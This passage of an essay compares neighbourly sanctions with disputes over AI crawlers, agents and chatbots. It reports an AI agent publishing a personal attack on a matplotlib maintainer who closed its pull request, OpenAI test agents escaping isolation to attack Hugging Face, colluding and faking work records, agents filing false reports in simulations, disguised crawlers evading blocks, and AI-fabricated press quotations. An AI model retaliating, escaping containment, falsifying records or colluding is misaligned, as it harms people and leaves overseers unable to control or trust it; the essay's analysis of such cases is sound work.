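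The Cloudflare team registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them in robots.txt files, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity gave detailed answers. The team reported that when Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, requests followed from a program disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, which switched network addresses when it was blocked too. They estimated 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

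CyberScoop reports that a Perplexity spokesperson dismissed the post as a "sales pitch" and denied that the bot was Perplexity's. In a longer reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity argued that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers for many companies and handled fewer than 45,000 requests a day for Perplexity. It also argued that a program fetching a page because someone has just asked about it is acting for that person and isn't a crawler.

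If the first argument is right, at most 1.5 per cent of the disguised traffic was Perplexity's. That still wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe pages on domains nobody outside Cloudflare knew about. Its spokesperson said Cloudflare's screenshots showed that no content had been accessed, which contradicts Cloudflare's account. But Cloudflare didn't publish enough of its method for outsiders to check the traffic figures, and it sells tools for blocking crawlers, so alarm about them is good for its business. In Shasta County, by contrast, most people could judge for themselves whether a story about a bad neighbour was true, as such stories were supposed to be.

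Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the disguised crawler to a blocking rule that even its free customers could use. Perplexity didn't apologise. Search Engine Land's *AI search fight* reports that the company kept insisting that rules for traditional crawlers shouldn't apply to it, and plenty of people agreed. It is unclear whether the disguised requests stopped. By mid-2026, Cloudflare's public directory, Radar, listed Perplexity's assistant crawler along with a way to check that a request comes from it.

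### Traps

Some owners have turned to traps, which let a crawler in and keep it occupied with useless pages. In January 2025 a programmer using the name Aaron B released Nepenthes, named after a carnivorous plant. It serves crawlers slow-loading pages of generated text whose links lead only to more such pages. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B said he was angry about where the internet was heading and wanted to cause "real pain" to those in charge. He had also heard that Anthropic's crawler hit the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day. On his website, he describes the program as deliberately malicious and warns people not to use it unless they are comfortable with that.

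Cloudflare offered a milder version two months later. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes hidden links, shown only to suspected scrapers, that lead to a set of AI-generated pages. The pages contain real scientific facts, to avoid spreading falsehoods, but nothing from the site itself. Any visitor that goes four links deep is almost certainly a bot, so Cloudflare adds it to its list of offenders.

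Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because a block alerts the company that runs the crawler, which then changes its tactics. That makes sense for defence and for catching bots, but a company that doesn't notice a penalty has no reason to behave better, just as Frank Ellis had none while Doug Heinz was secretly penning Ellis's cattle.

There is decent evidence that traps can hold a crawler, but hardly any that they deter one. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sent a crawler through a trap called Iocaine and through an ordinary site of similar design. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, it still had more than 5,000 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests, so only its own limits would have ended the visit. Silvers's imaginary company received a billion requests in five months, which is evidence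 against the idea that endless worthless pages drive crawlers away.

Traps probably cost a crawler's operator too little to matter. One page in Silvers's logs was about 23 kilobytes. If that was typical, GPTBot's 151 million requests totalled about 3.5 terabytes. At an assumed 5 cents a gigabyte for fetching and handling, OpenAI would have wasted about 175 dollars. A slow trap like Nepenthes also holds connections open, but a company can crawl thousands of other sites in the meantime.

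Traps that serve nonsense might do more damage if the text ended up in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues found pages generated by three such tools in the Common Crawl web archive. They searched 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public training dataset built from that archive, and found one page of Nepenthes text. The public filtering methods they tried removed most trap text. The researchers didn't train a model on the text that got through, so its effect is unknown. AI companies don't disclose what they filter.

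Some of the harm falls on innocent people. Aaron B reported that his trap had caught Google's crawler too, and an owner who confuses a search engine may lose readers. Common Crawl now stores pages of gibberish for everyone who uses it. Some services go further and serve plausible text and code with deliberate errors, which could eventually mislead a programmer who has never scraped anything. Owners also pay for the pages they serve. At its peak, Silvers's site answered about 1,500 requests a second, and he managed only because someone donated the computers and the network. Cloudflare limits the harm by letting verified crawlers bypass its maze and asking search engines not to index the maze.

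Perhaps for these reasons, people seem to talk about traps more than they use them. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 actions against AI in Reddit posts, and only 64 involved traps.

### Signs and barriers in court

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag and more than 40 other titles, had used robots.txt to ask OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay off its sites. It sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging that GPTBot copied the sites anyway. It also claimed that ignoring robots.txt broke section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

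In December 2025 District Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in *In re OpenAI*. He reasoned that a robots.txt file controls access no more than a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" controls access to a lawn. The statute covers measures that make a visitor apply some information, process or treatment to get in, and a crawler can reach these pages just by ignoring the request. Stein added that even if the file did control access, disregarding it wouldn't be circumvention, which is more like breaking in or decrypting something. He distinguished a 2007 case in which a robots.txt file had actually kept people from viewing archived pages.

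On his blog, Barry Sookman (2025) calls this the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. It is also narrow. OpenAI's motion did not cover Ziff Davis's main claims, about the copying itself, and those claims went ahead. Law professor Eric Goldman notes in his blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the ruling leaves open whether ignoring a robots.txt file could count as trespass or break computer-access law. He found only 17 results for robots.txt in a database of US cases.

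Owners who build a real barrier have done better, though not reliably. Google uses SearchGuard, which internetcases describes as a set of puzzles and hidden tests that separate people from bots. Reddit sued SerpApi, a small company that sells copies of Google's search results, and Perplexity, which allegedly used those copies to obtain Reddit posts. In July 2026 a New York judge let most of the case proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he found such a system can count as an access control even if it lets any human visitor see the pages. He dismissed some of the other claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026).

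Google sued SerpApi over the same system in California, but the judge dismissed its copyright claims because Google hadn't plausibly alleged that it ran SearchGuard with the authority of those who owned the copyright in the results (Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*). The judge dismissed what remained of the suit on 9 November 2026, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). The two courts answered different questions, but an owner would struggle to predict from their rulings whether a barrier will hold up in court. Another New York judge has let a suit go ahead against Runway AI over YouTube videos it allegedly scraped for training (Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). None of these rulings decides who finally wins.

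European law gives the posted request much more force than American law does. As Lawenda explains, anyone may mine lawfully accessible content in the EU unless the rightholder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means", and providers of general-purpose AI models have to identify and respect the reservation. A line in robots.txt can serve as a reservation. An American owner who relies on section 1201, by contrast, has reason to skip the request and put up a barrier.

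### What neighbours have and websites lack

Crawlers keep returning to the same sites, so in one sense the dealings are repeated. But unlike neighbours, many site owners don't know who is visiting. The busiest visitor to Silvers's site, which he identified as a crawler for Alibaba's Qwen models, presented itself as a phone browser arriving from a Google search. A penalty can't build a reputation for either side if the site owner can't recognise the offender when it returns. Reliable identification of AI agents would help.

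Owners also have little to withhold. A Shasta rancher who let his cows stray might need his neighbour's help with a fence next month, but losing one small site barely affects an AI company. Search engines sent visitors in return, and AI weakens that exchange. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults, who clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits with an AI summary and 15 per cent of those without. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits with one. Pew didn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Cloudflare says it is 750 times harder to get a visitor from OpenAI than it used to be from Google, and 30,000 times harder from Anthropic, though Cloudflare has an interest in making the figures look bad.

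Owners have more power when they act together. *terms.txt* reports that by April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in several training collections. An AI company would notice losing that much text. Some publishers have signed deals with AI companies such as Perplexity, and a large publisher can refuse to renew its deal. The owner of a small site is more like Ellis's neighbours, who needed him to care about their opinion when he didn't.

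The two sides also disagree about what counts as a crossing. In August 2025, Cloudflare cited OpenAI as an example of good behaviour, but PPC Land reports that OpenAI has since dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. OpenAI now warns that the rules "may not apply" because a user starts each visit, which is roughly Perplexity's argument. Anthropic has promised that all three of its bots will follow robots.txt. Kozak (2024), in *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, had already suggested that the problem was the robots.txt standard, which leaves room for argument about what a crawler is.

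A website's posted request to AI crawlers may not show what its owner wants. On the Czech sites that Lawenda studied, default settings chosen by shop platforms and hosting companies produced 78 per cent of the opt-outs. Where owners had to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1 per cent did. Presumably some of the others don't mind AI training and some have never heard of the setting.

The operators argue that people put these pages on the open web for anyone to read. Perplexity compares its assistant to a human assistant who looks something up, and warns of a two-tiered internet in which infrastructure companies decide whose tools may read a page. SerpApi (2026) argues that Reddit's users posted freely and in public before the company tried to charge for what they wrote. Masnick (2026) adds in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that toll booths meant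 for AI companies end up shutting out everyone else, and that Google built its own business on scraping.

This argument is persuasive when a person asks about one page and a program fetches it, but much less so for bulk collection. A single visit does a website no harm, but iFixit had a million in a day, and an owner who agreed to let people read the site had not agreed to pay for that much traffic. Assistants fall somewhere in between, because they may fetch only one page at a time, but the reader never sees the advertisement that paid for it.

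Website owners and AI companies may be moving closer to agreement, at least on training. Search Engine World (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to support a shared signal that lets a site refuse training by all participating companies. Until it does, owners have to name GPTBot in robots.txt to refuse training by OpenAI.

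## Two cases in which the AI system answers the human

In the disputes over crawlers, people penalize AI companies. In two other cases, an AI system responds to a person's conduct. In the first, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, publicly attacked a volunteer programmer for turning down its work. In the second, some of Anthropic's Claude models can end a chat with a user who keeps abusing them.

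### A refused contribution

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to the code by opening a *pull request*, which a maintainer accepts or closes. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change meant to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a newly released program for running such agents.

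Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. He wrote that the contributor was an AI agent, according to its own website, and that the task was intended for people. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says he closed it partly because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, which limits the reviewing that volunteers have to do. The other reason was that the maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue", meaning they had set it aside for people new to the project. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than the change would have taken. He left it undone so that a beginner could learn from it.

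The agent answered with a link to an article on its own blog. The article named Shambaugh in its title and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short post that takes its title from Shambaugh's own post.

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that whoever deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct. He called the article a wholly inappropriate response to a closed request, and said that anyone who disagreed with a decision should first leave a comment asking about it. Personal attacks like these would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held back because the situation was new and he wanted to see how it developed. The agent posted an apology dated 11 February, the same date as the attack. It called its response "personal and unfair" and acknowledged that it should have asked for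 clarification.

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

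### Straight to reputation

Shasta ranchers spread a story about a bad neighbour only after he had failed to make amends, but MJ Rathbun began with a public accusation. It could easily have asked Shambaugh a question first, and he could have explained about the beginners. OpenClaw's default instructions may have contributed. They direct an agent to have opinions and to "be resourceful before asking", which is close to the opposite of starting with a telephone call.

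The agent was also contesting a boundary that the project was entitled to set. The maintainers review the code and are responsible for it afterwards, so they can decide whose contributions to consider. A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the change on its merits, since the maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines. But they reached that conclusion only after further discussion. Even if the rule was unwise, the agent could have raised its objection with the project without attacking the man who applied it.

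The retaliation ratio is hard to calculate in this case because the agent had lost so little. Its operator had wasted some computing time at most, so almost any damage to Shambaugh's reputation would make the ratio very large.

Shambaugh also had much more to lose than the other side. He works under his own name, which colleagues and employers can search for. MJ Rathbun was a name its operator could drop and replace, and after a ban the operator could have opened another account with little trouble. The maintainers therefore could not impose a similar reputational penalty in return, at least while the operator stayed hidden.

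The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. People who read his account or the full exchange on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, were less likely to side with the agent. This is his own impression of comments about himself, but the pattern is believable because reading an accusation takes much less time than checking it.

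Such attacks could change how projects behave even if they were rare. Suppose a maintainer needs a minute to refuse an agent's code and an hour to review it, and an attack takes up 40 hours of his time in replies and worry. If one refusal in 50 leads to an attack, refusing takes about 0.8 hours on average, which is still less than reviewing. If one in 30 does, refusing takes more than 1.3 hours, and he would save time by reviewing whatever the agents sent him. Shambaugh worries that one person running a hundred agents could harass thousands of people in this way. In his own case, though, the attack didn't get the code accepted into matplotlib.

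Shambaugh thought a person might have told the agent to write the article, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or the agent might have written it unprompted. OpenClaw agents can rewrite the file that describes their personality, and this one may have treated the refusal as an attack on its role as a helpful scientific programmer. Shambaugh thought it made little difference which was true, because either way people now faced attacks that nobody could trace. One commenter strongly disagreed, and thought the operator had very probably meant to punish Shambaugh.

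Shambaugh is right as far as the person under attack is concerned, but whether the operator ordered the attack matters more to anyone choosing a response. An operator who ordered it deserves a harsher penalty than one who failed to supervise a program. In both cases the penalty has to reach the operator, because only the operator can switch the agent off.

The value of the apology is hard to judge. A villager in Hirano who apologised had to pay in sake and go on living among the people he had wronged. An agent can generate an apology in seconds, and the apology makes future attacks less likely only if the agent or its operator changes the instructions that led to the first attack.

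### Invented quotations in the press

The technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the affair with several quotations that it attributed to Shambaugh's blog, but he had never written them. Ars Technica withdrew the story and, according to Shambaugh, admitted in a brief statement that AI had fabricated the quotations.

How the quotations came about is less certain. His blog blocks AI programs, much as many website owners block crawlers, and he had tried to turn the block off but couldn't work out how. He guessed that the journalists had asked ChatGPT or a similar system to find quotations or write the whole article, and that it made up plausible ones when it couldn't open the page.

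One invented sentence warned that AI agents could publish personal attacks at scale. This is close to Shambaugh's actual view, which may be why the editors missed the fabrication. The fabrication harmed him less than the agent's article did, but a person defending his reputation needs others to report his side accurately, and a professional news site had failed to do so.

### When Claude ends a chat

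In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end chats with users. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the feature is for extreme cases of persistent harm or abuse and was developed mainly as part of the company's research on AI welfare.

The following year, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new rule for users on 8 October, effective 12 November. The company's *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company said the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and testing or research on the models remain acceptable.

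The possible responses, from mild to harsh, are as follows:

| Response | Who takes it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the conversation | Claude | The reply the user wanted |
| Ending the chat | Claude | The use of that chat |
| Warning | Anthropic | Nothing yet |
| Slowing or limiting access | Anthropic | Part of the service |
| Suspending or terminating access | Anthropic | The service, temporarily or for good |

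The first two steps come in a fixed order, since Claude is supposed to end a chat only after attempts to redirect the user have failed. *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic* adds that Claude stays in the conversation if there are signs of self-harm, a crisis or urgent danger. Anthropic's own penalties are less predictable because it lists them as things it may do about any suspected violation, without promising to start with the mildest. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that the October revision added warnings to the list.

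Ending a chat barely penalises the user. He can't continue that conversation, but he can immediately open a new one or branch off from an earlier message, and his other chats are unaffected. It therefore does poorly on the deterrence condition, since it would hardly put off anyone who enjoys being cruel to a chatbot. It is more like walking away from an unpleasant neighbour who can ring the doorbell again a few seconds later.

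When he does, Claude may not recognise him. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) notes that Claude has an optional memory that can carry context from one chat to another. Without it, each new chat starts at the bottom of the ladder, however many earlier ones Claude has ended. Only Anthropic can keep a tally for each account. The company also forbids people it has banned from returning under a different account, which would otherwise be an easy way to escape the tally.

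A weak penalty has advantages here because "needless" cruelty is hard to recognise. A novelist drafting a torture scene and a researcher testing how a model responds to threats could both look abusive. If Claude wrongly ends a chat with one of them, that person loses a few minutes, whereas a mistaken ban could take away a tool they use for work. Ending a chat also gives the user no reasonable motive for revenge, while MJ Rathbun's article gave Shambaugh a real grievance.

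### What is known about enforcement

Ending the chat remains Anthropic's main response to abuse on Claude.ai, its chat service, and Claude Code, its programming tool. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, cites someone at Anthropic's developer account who said this in a reply on X. She also points out that the new rule against cruelty doesn't mention bans, but the policy's general list of penalties applies to every rule, so Anthropic could close an account for breaking this one.

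Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends chats. Without them, outsiders can't check Anthropic's assurance that the vast majority of users will never have a chat ended, or find out whether users behave better in their next chat after Claude ends one.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000, or about one in ten, succeeded. These figures cover violations of every kind and predate the rule on cruelty. They don't show how many of the other bans were mistaken, because the appeals would leave out both spammers with disposable accounts and innocent users who gave up.

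### Does protecting a model make it harder to control?

A penalty for abusing Claude protects a victim only if Claude can be wronged. When Anthropic introduced Claude's ability to end chats, it wrote that it remained "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. It presented the measure as one of several easy precautions in case they do. If a few abusive users each lose one chat, even a small chance that the models can suffer might justify the measure.

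Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, disputes that such measures have few drawbacks. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic announced its rule, he argues that controlling AI more capable than humanity will be hard enough already, and that controlling a system that believes it may be conscious and have rights "may well be impossible". He mainly criticises the constitution on which Anthropic trains Claude, a document that describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain.

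Suleyman also considers Anthropic's reasoning circular. The company trains Claude on a text about its possible inner life, and people then take Claude's remarks about its inner life as a sign that it may have one. According to Goa, Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15 to 20 per cent chance of being conscious when Anthropic asked. Suleyman is right that such an answer is poor evidence, since a model with this training would probably give it whether or not it had any experiences. But that doesn't show that the model has none. To argue that, he relies on the view that consciousness probably requires a living body. He concedes that the science isn't settled, so his flat statement that AIs are not conscious goes beyond his evidence.

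He illustrates the stakes with roughly 1,200 AI agents that built a secret message board and coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed humans were unjustly imprisoning them. The agents were trying to score well on a test, so the incident shows that AI systems can escape control without any such belief. The belief would plausibly make matters worse, but the incident can't show that.

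MJ Rathbun may be a closer example. OpenClaw's default personality file includes the line "You're becoming someone." If Shambaugh's second explanation is right, the agent attacked him because it treated a routine refusal as a threat to its identity, much like the behaviour Suleyman fears. But the cause is disputed, and the file also encouraged the agent to have opinions and act without asking.

The objection is weaker against the rule for users. Anthropic could forbid people to abuse its models without teaching the models anything about their own status. The ability to end chats is closer to what worries Suleyman, because it lets a model stop serving someone partly for the model's own sake. But Anthropic decides when Claude may use it, and Claude can only leave the conversation.

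TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that Suleyman has since repeated his objection on the Forward Future podcast. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) adds that Microsoft won't adopt comparable measures and that he would oppose them for as long as he holds his post. If both companies keep to their positions, researchers could compare how readily their models accept correction. But the models differ in so many other ways that a fairer test would train two copies of one model, one with the passages on welfare and one without.

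## What a ladder between humans and AI systems would need

A rancher in Oak Run who angered his neighbours was still the same person on the same ranch a week later, but an AI agent's operator can copy, alter or rename it within hours, and the agent may have no record of an earlier dispute. Researchers have begun to test how penalties work under these conditions, mostly in simulations with AI agents on both sides.

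### Penalties in simulated markets and fisheries

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated a market with two firms, each run by a language model. The firms made the same two products and decided every round how much of each to sell. They could not talk to each other, but they could collude by each leaving one product to the other, and both could then earn more.

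In one version of the market, no rule forbade this. In another, the firms' written instructions banned it. In the last version, a program watched the firms' output and imposed penalties, starting with a warning that cost nothing. Further penalties took 35, then 75, then 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, and as a last resort the program shut the firm out of the market for several rounds. A public rule file listed these penalties, and both firms received a notice of their status every round.

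The researchers ran each version 90 times, with three models in six pairings. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without a rule, 44.4 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. The small improvement under the written ban was unreliable, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, they colluded more with the ban than without it.

Fines this large can make collusion unprofitable even if the program misses some of it. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from 100 to 130. A 35 per cent fine takes 45.5, so collusion no longer pays if the program catches it in more than about two-thirds of rounds. At 75 per cent, catching it in a third of rounds is enough. But the threat of penalties was seldom enough on its own. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

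The experiment compared enforcement with no enforcement, so it can't show that rising penalties work better than a flat fine. The program penalised signs that each firm was specialising in one product, and the researchers used much the same signs to measure collusion. A firm might have learned to reduce those signs while colluding in some other way. Total profits did fall by 16 per cent, which suggests more competition, although the fines account for part of the drop.

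In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had AI agents monitor one another. They simulated a social network where agents advertised products, a contest between chatbots for users' votes, and a lake where agents fished from a shared stock. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a single report permanently removed the accused. Half of the agents were misaligned, either through extra training on harmful but unrelated material, such as bad medical advice, or through instructions to win at all costs.

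On the social network and in the chatbot contest, the agents with the harmful training filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. The system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. At the lake, the same kind of agent mostly reported real overfishing, presumably because it lost fish to anyone who took too many. Agents told to win at all costs filed false reports that removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

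Ye and Steinhardt then added a small language model to check the reports, and a reliability score that fell more steeply with each false report an agent made. Their best system wrongly removed good agents at half the rate of the simplest one, for the same rate of correct removals. But the escalating penalty applied only to false reports. Removal was still the only penalty for breaking any other rule, so this experiment doesn't test graduated sanctions for ordinary offences either.

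AI agents also may not choose to live under sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could punish and reward one another or a group whose members could not. Llama 3.3 70B almost always chose the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early *reasoning model* (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), chose that group 28 per cent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. One version of o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but contributed only 11 tokens.

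People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Every model did the opposite, even though each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target and each token spent on a reward gave the target only one. The models date from early 2025 or before, and two of the results rest on a single run each. The study is therefore weak evidence about current systems, but it is still a reason to test whether agents will police one another before relying on them to do so.

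### The agent, the fence and the owner

Shasta farmers kept a cow out with a fence and telephoned its owner, not expecting the cow itself to learn from a penalty. People can similarly block an AI agent and contact its owner, but they can also threaten the agent itself, which may be able to read the threat and act on it.

| Approach | How it reduces crossings | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring the agent | The agent expects to lose by crossing | Knowledge of the penalty and something to lose |
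| Containing the agent | The agent can't cross, or can do less harm | Control over what the agent can reach |
| Penalising the operator | The operator supervises, changes or stops the agent | A way to trace the agent to its operator |

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines these approaches in a proposed knowledge store that AI agents write and review together. A misbehaving agent first gets a warning, then a limit on how much it may submit, then a suspension and finally a ban. At the higher steps, the system also notifies the agent's operator. Johnson expects the sanctions to deter agents that remember them and operators who pay attention. In all other cases, they limit the damage. If an agent submits 1,000 false entries a day, a limit of ten prevents 99 per cent of the damage even if the agent never notices. Johnson's simulation of the store with 100 agents never used the sanctions,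 so their effect is untested.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes other penalties, such as lowering an agent's score while it is still learning or taking away its tools and memory. Lowering the score changes the agent as well as penalising it, so it can prevent later offences that nobody would have detected. But only someone who controls the agent's training can do this. A website owner can at most keep the agent off their own site, and the agent can then go to another.

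### How sanctions reached OpenAI

All three approaches were used after about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

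The threat of a penalty did not stop the agents. Their instructions allowed only one method for each task and warned that any other would count as failure, but in many cases the permitted method could not work. Their reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet most joined in to help one another cheat. They also wrongly expected an automatic checker to read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, though the fakes they found were small tests.

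A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent can avoid it by obeying. An agent with an impossible task would have failed even if it had obeyed, so the threat of failure gave it no reason to obey. The threat mainly encouraged the agents to hide what they were doing.

Containment also failed, because the agents got out of an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more strictly, further restricting their internet access and adding monitoring.

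OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a report on 26 August. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. These steps look like a sanction ladder in hindsight, but nobody had announced their order beforehand, so they can't have done much to make OpenAI careful in July.

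The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew were dangerous, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Frank Ellis's neighbours likewise had to pay for their own fences.

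*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. That may be true, but it is a better reason to hold the other labs to the same standard than to spare OpenAI.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. California is asking for 2,500 dollars per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the court counted 80 incidents against both entities, the penalty would be 400,000 dollars, which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it instead counted a million misled users, the penalty would be 5 billion dollars. The state also wants OpenAI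 to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change them could matter more than a small fine, because OpenAI could not simply pay and carry on as before.

### Someone who can be found again

Idowu and colleagues point out that operators can copy, modify or restart agents at almost no cost. If a platform penalises one model, its developer can release a version that differs by 1 per cent and start with a clean record. Nobody has settled how different a version must be to count as a new agent.

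A ban on an AI agent penalises its operator only by the cost of replacing the agent. Suppose an operator gains 50 dollars from each crossing, and a site catches half of all crossings and bans an agent the first time it is caught. On average, each agent crosses twice before it is banned and earns its operator 100 dollars. If a replacement costs less than that, the ban does not deter the operator.

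A platform can make new identities less valuable. Johnson would give newcomers very little influence and no right to review other agents' work until they built up a record. A banned agent that returned under another name would have to start from the bottom, but so would every honest newcomer.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) instead propose a public registry that links each agent to an identified person or company, and they want organisations to admit only registered agents. They argue that existing technical systems can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. With a registry, it would matter much less whether a modified agent was still the same one, since the same person would be responsible for both versions. But the registry could not identify operators who did not register their agents, and these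 would probably include the ones people most wanted to find.

Recognising a returning agent is of limited use if the agent has forgotten its last penalty. Johnson suggests a status page where agents and operators can look up their standing, and would hold them responsible for checking it. In the simulated market, the program put each firm's status into its instructions every round, so the firms did not have to look it up. A website owner cannot add to a visiting agent's instructions in this way, so if the agent has no memory of its own, the owner has to reach an operator who can remember the penalty.

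### Something to lose

The firms in the simulated market were supposed to maximise profit, so a fine took away what they were pursuing. But an agent whose only goal is to finish a task this afternoon has no use for anyone's goodwill next year, much like a neighbour who is about to move away.

Wijk and colleagues found that some agents looked for others with little of their budget left and recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. A recruiter told one agent that it had no score to lose. Some agents took such risks for the benefit of the group, so a penalty aimed at a single agent may not deter agents that are working together.

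Operators usually last longer than their agents and own more. A platform could therefore require a deposit that the operator would lose after a proven crossing. With the same 50-dollar gain and the same odds of detection, any deposit above 100 dollars would make a single crossing unprofitable. The deposit would also keep out some volunteers and students, while a large company could lose many deposits without changing its behaviour.

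A law could go further and make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it does, even if they were not at fault. Blycha and colleagues treat this *strict liability* as an open question. They warn that operators who could not manage or insure the risk might stop using agents, including useful ones.

### A boundary both sides can read

Website owners and AI companies disagree about which programs robots.txt covers. The public rule file in the simulated market was far more precise. It listed each status a firm could have, what would change that status and what penalty came next, so a firm could tell what would happen if it offended again.

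Exact limits also tell an offender how far it can go. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Idowu and colleagues worry instead that agents would avoid useful cooperation because it looked too much like collusion. A mild first penalty reduces this second risk for agents, as it does for neighbours. But clear limits help mainly with agents that mean to comply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood their instructions and worked hard to get around them.

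People need to be able to read the boundary too, and Anthropic's ban on "needless" cruelty to Claude leaves them to guess what counts.

### Accusations that someone can check

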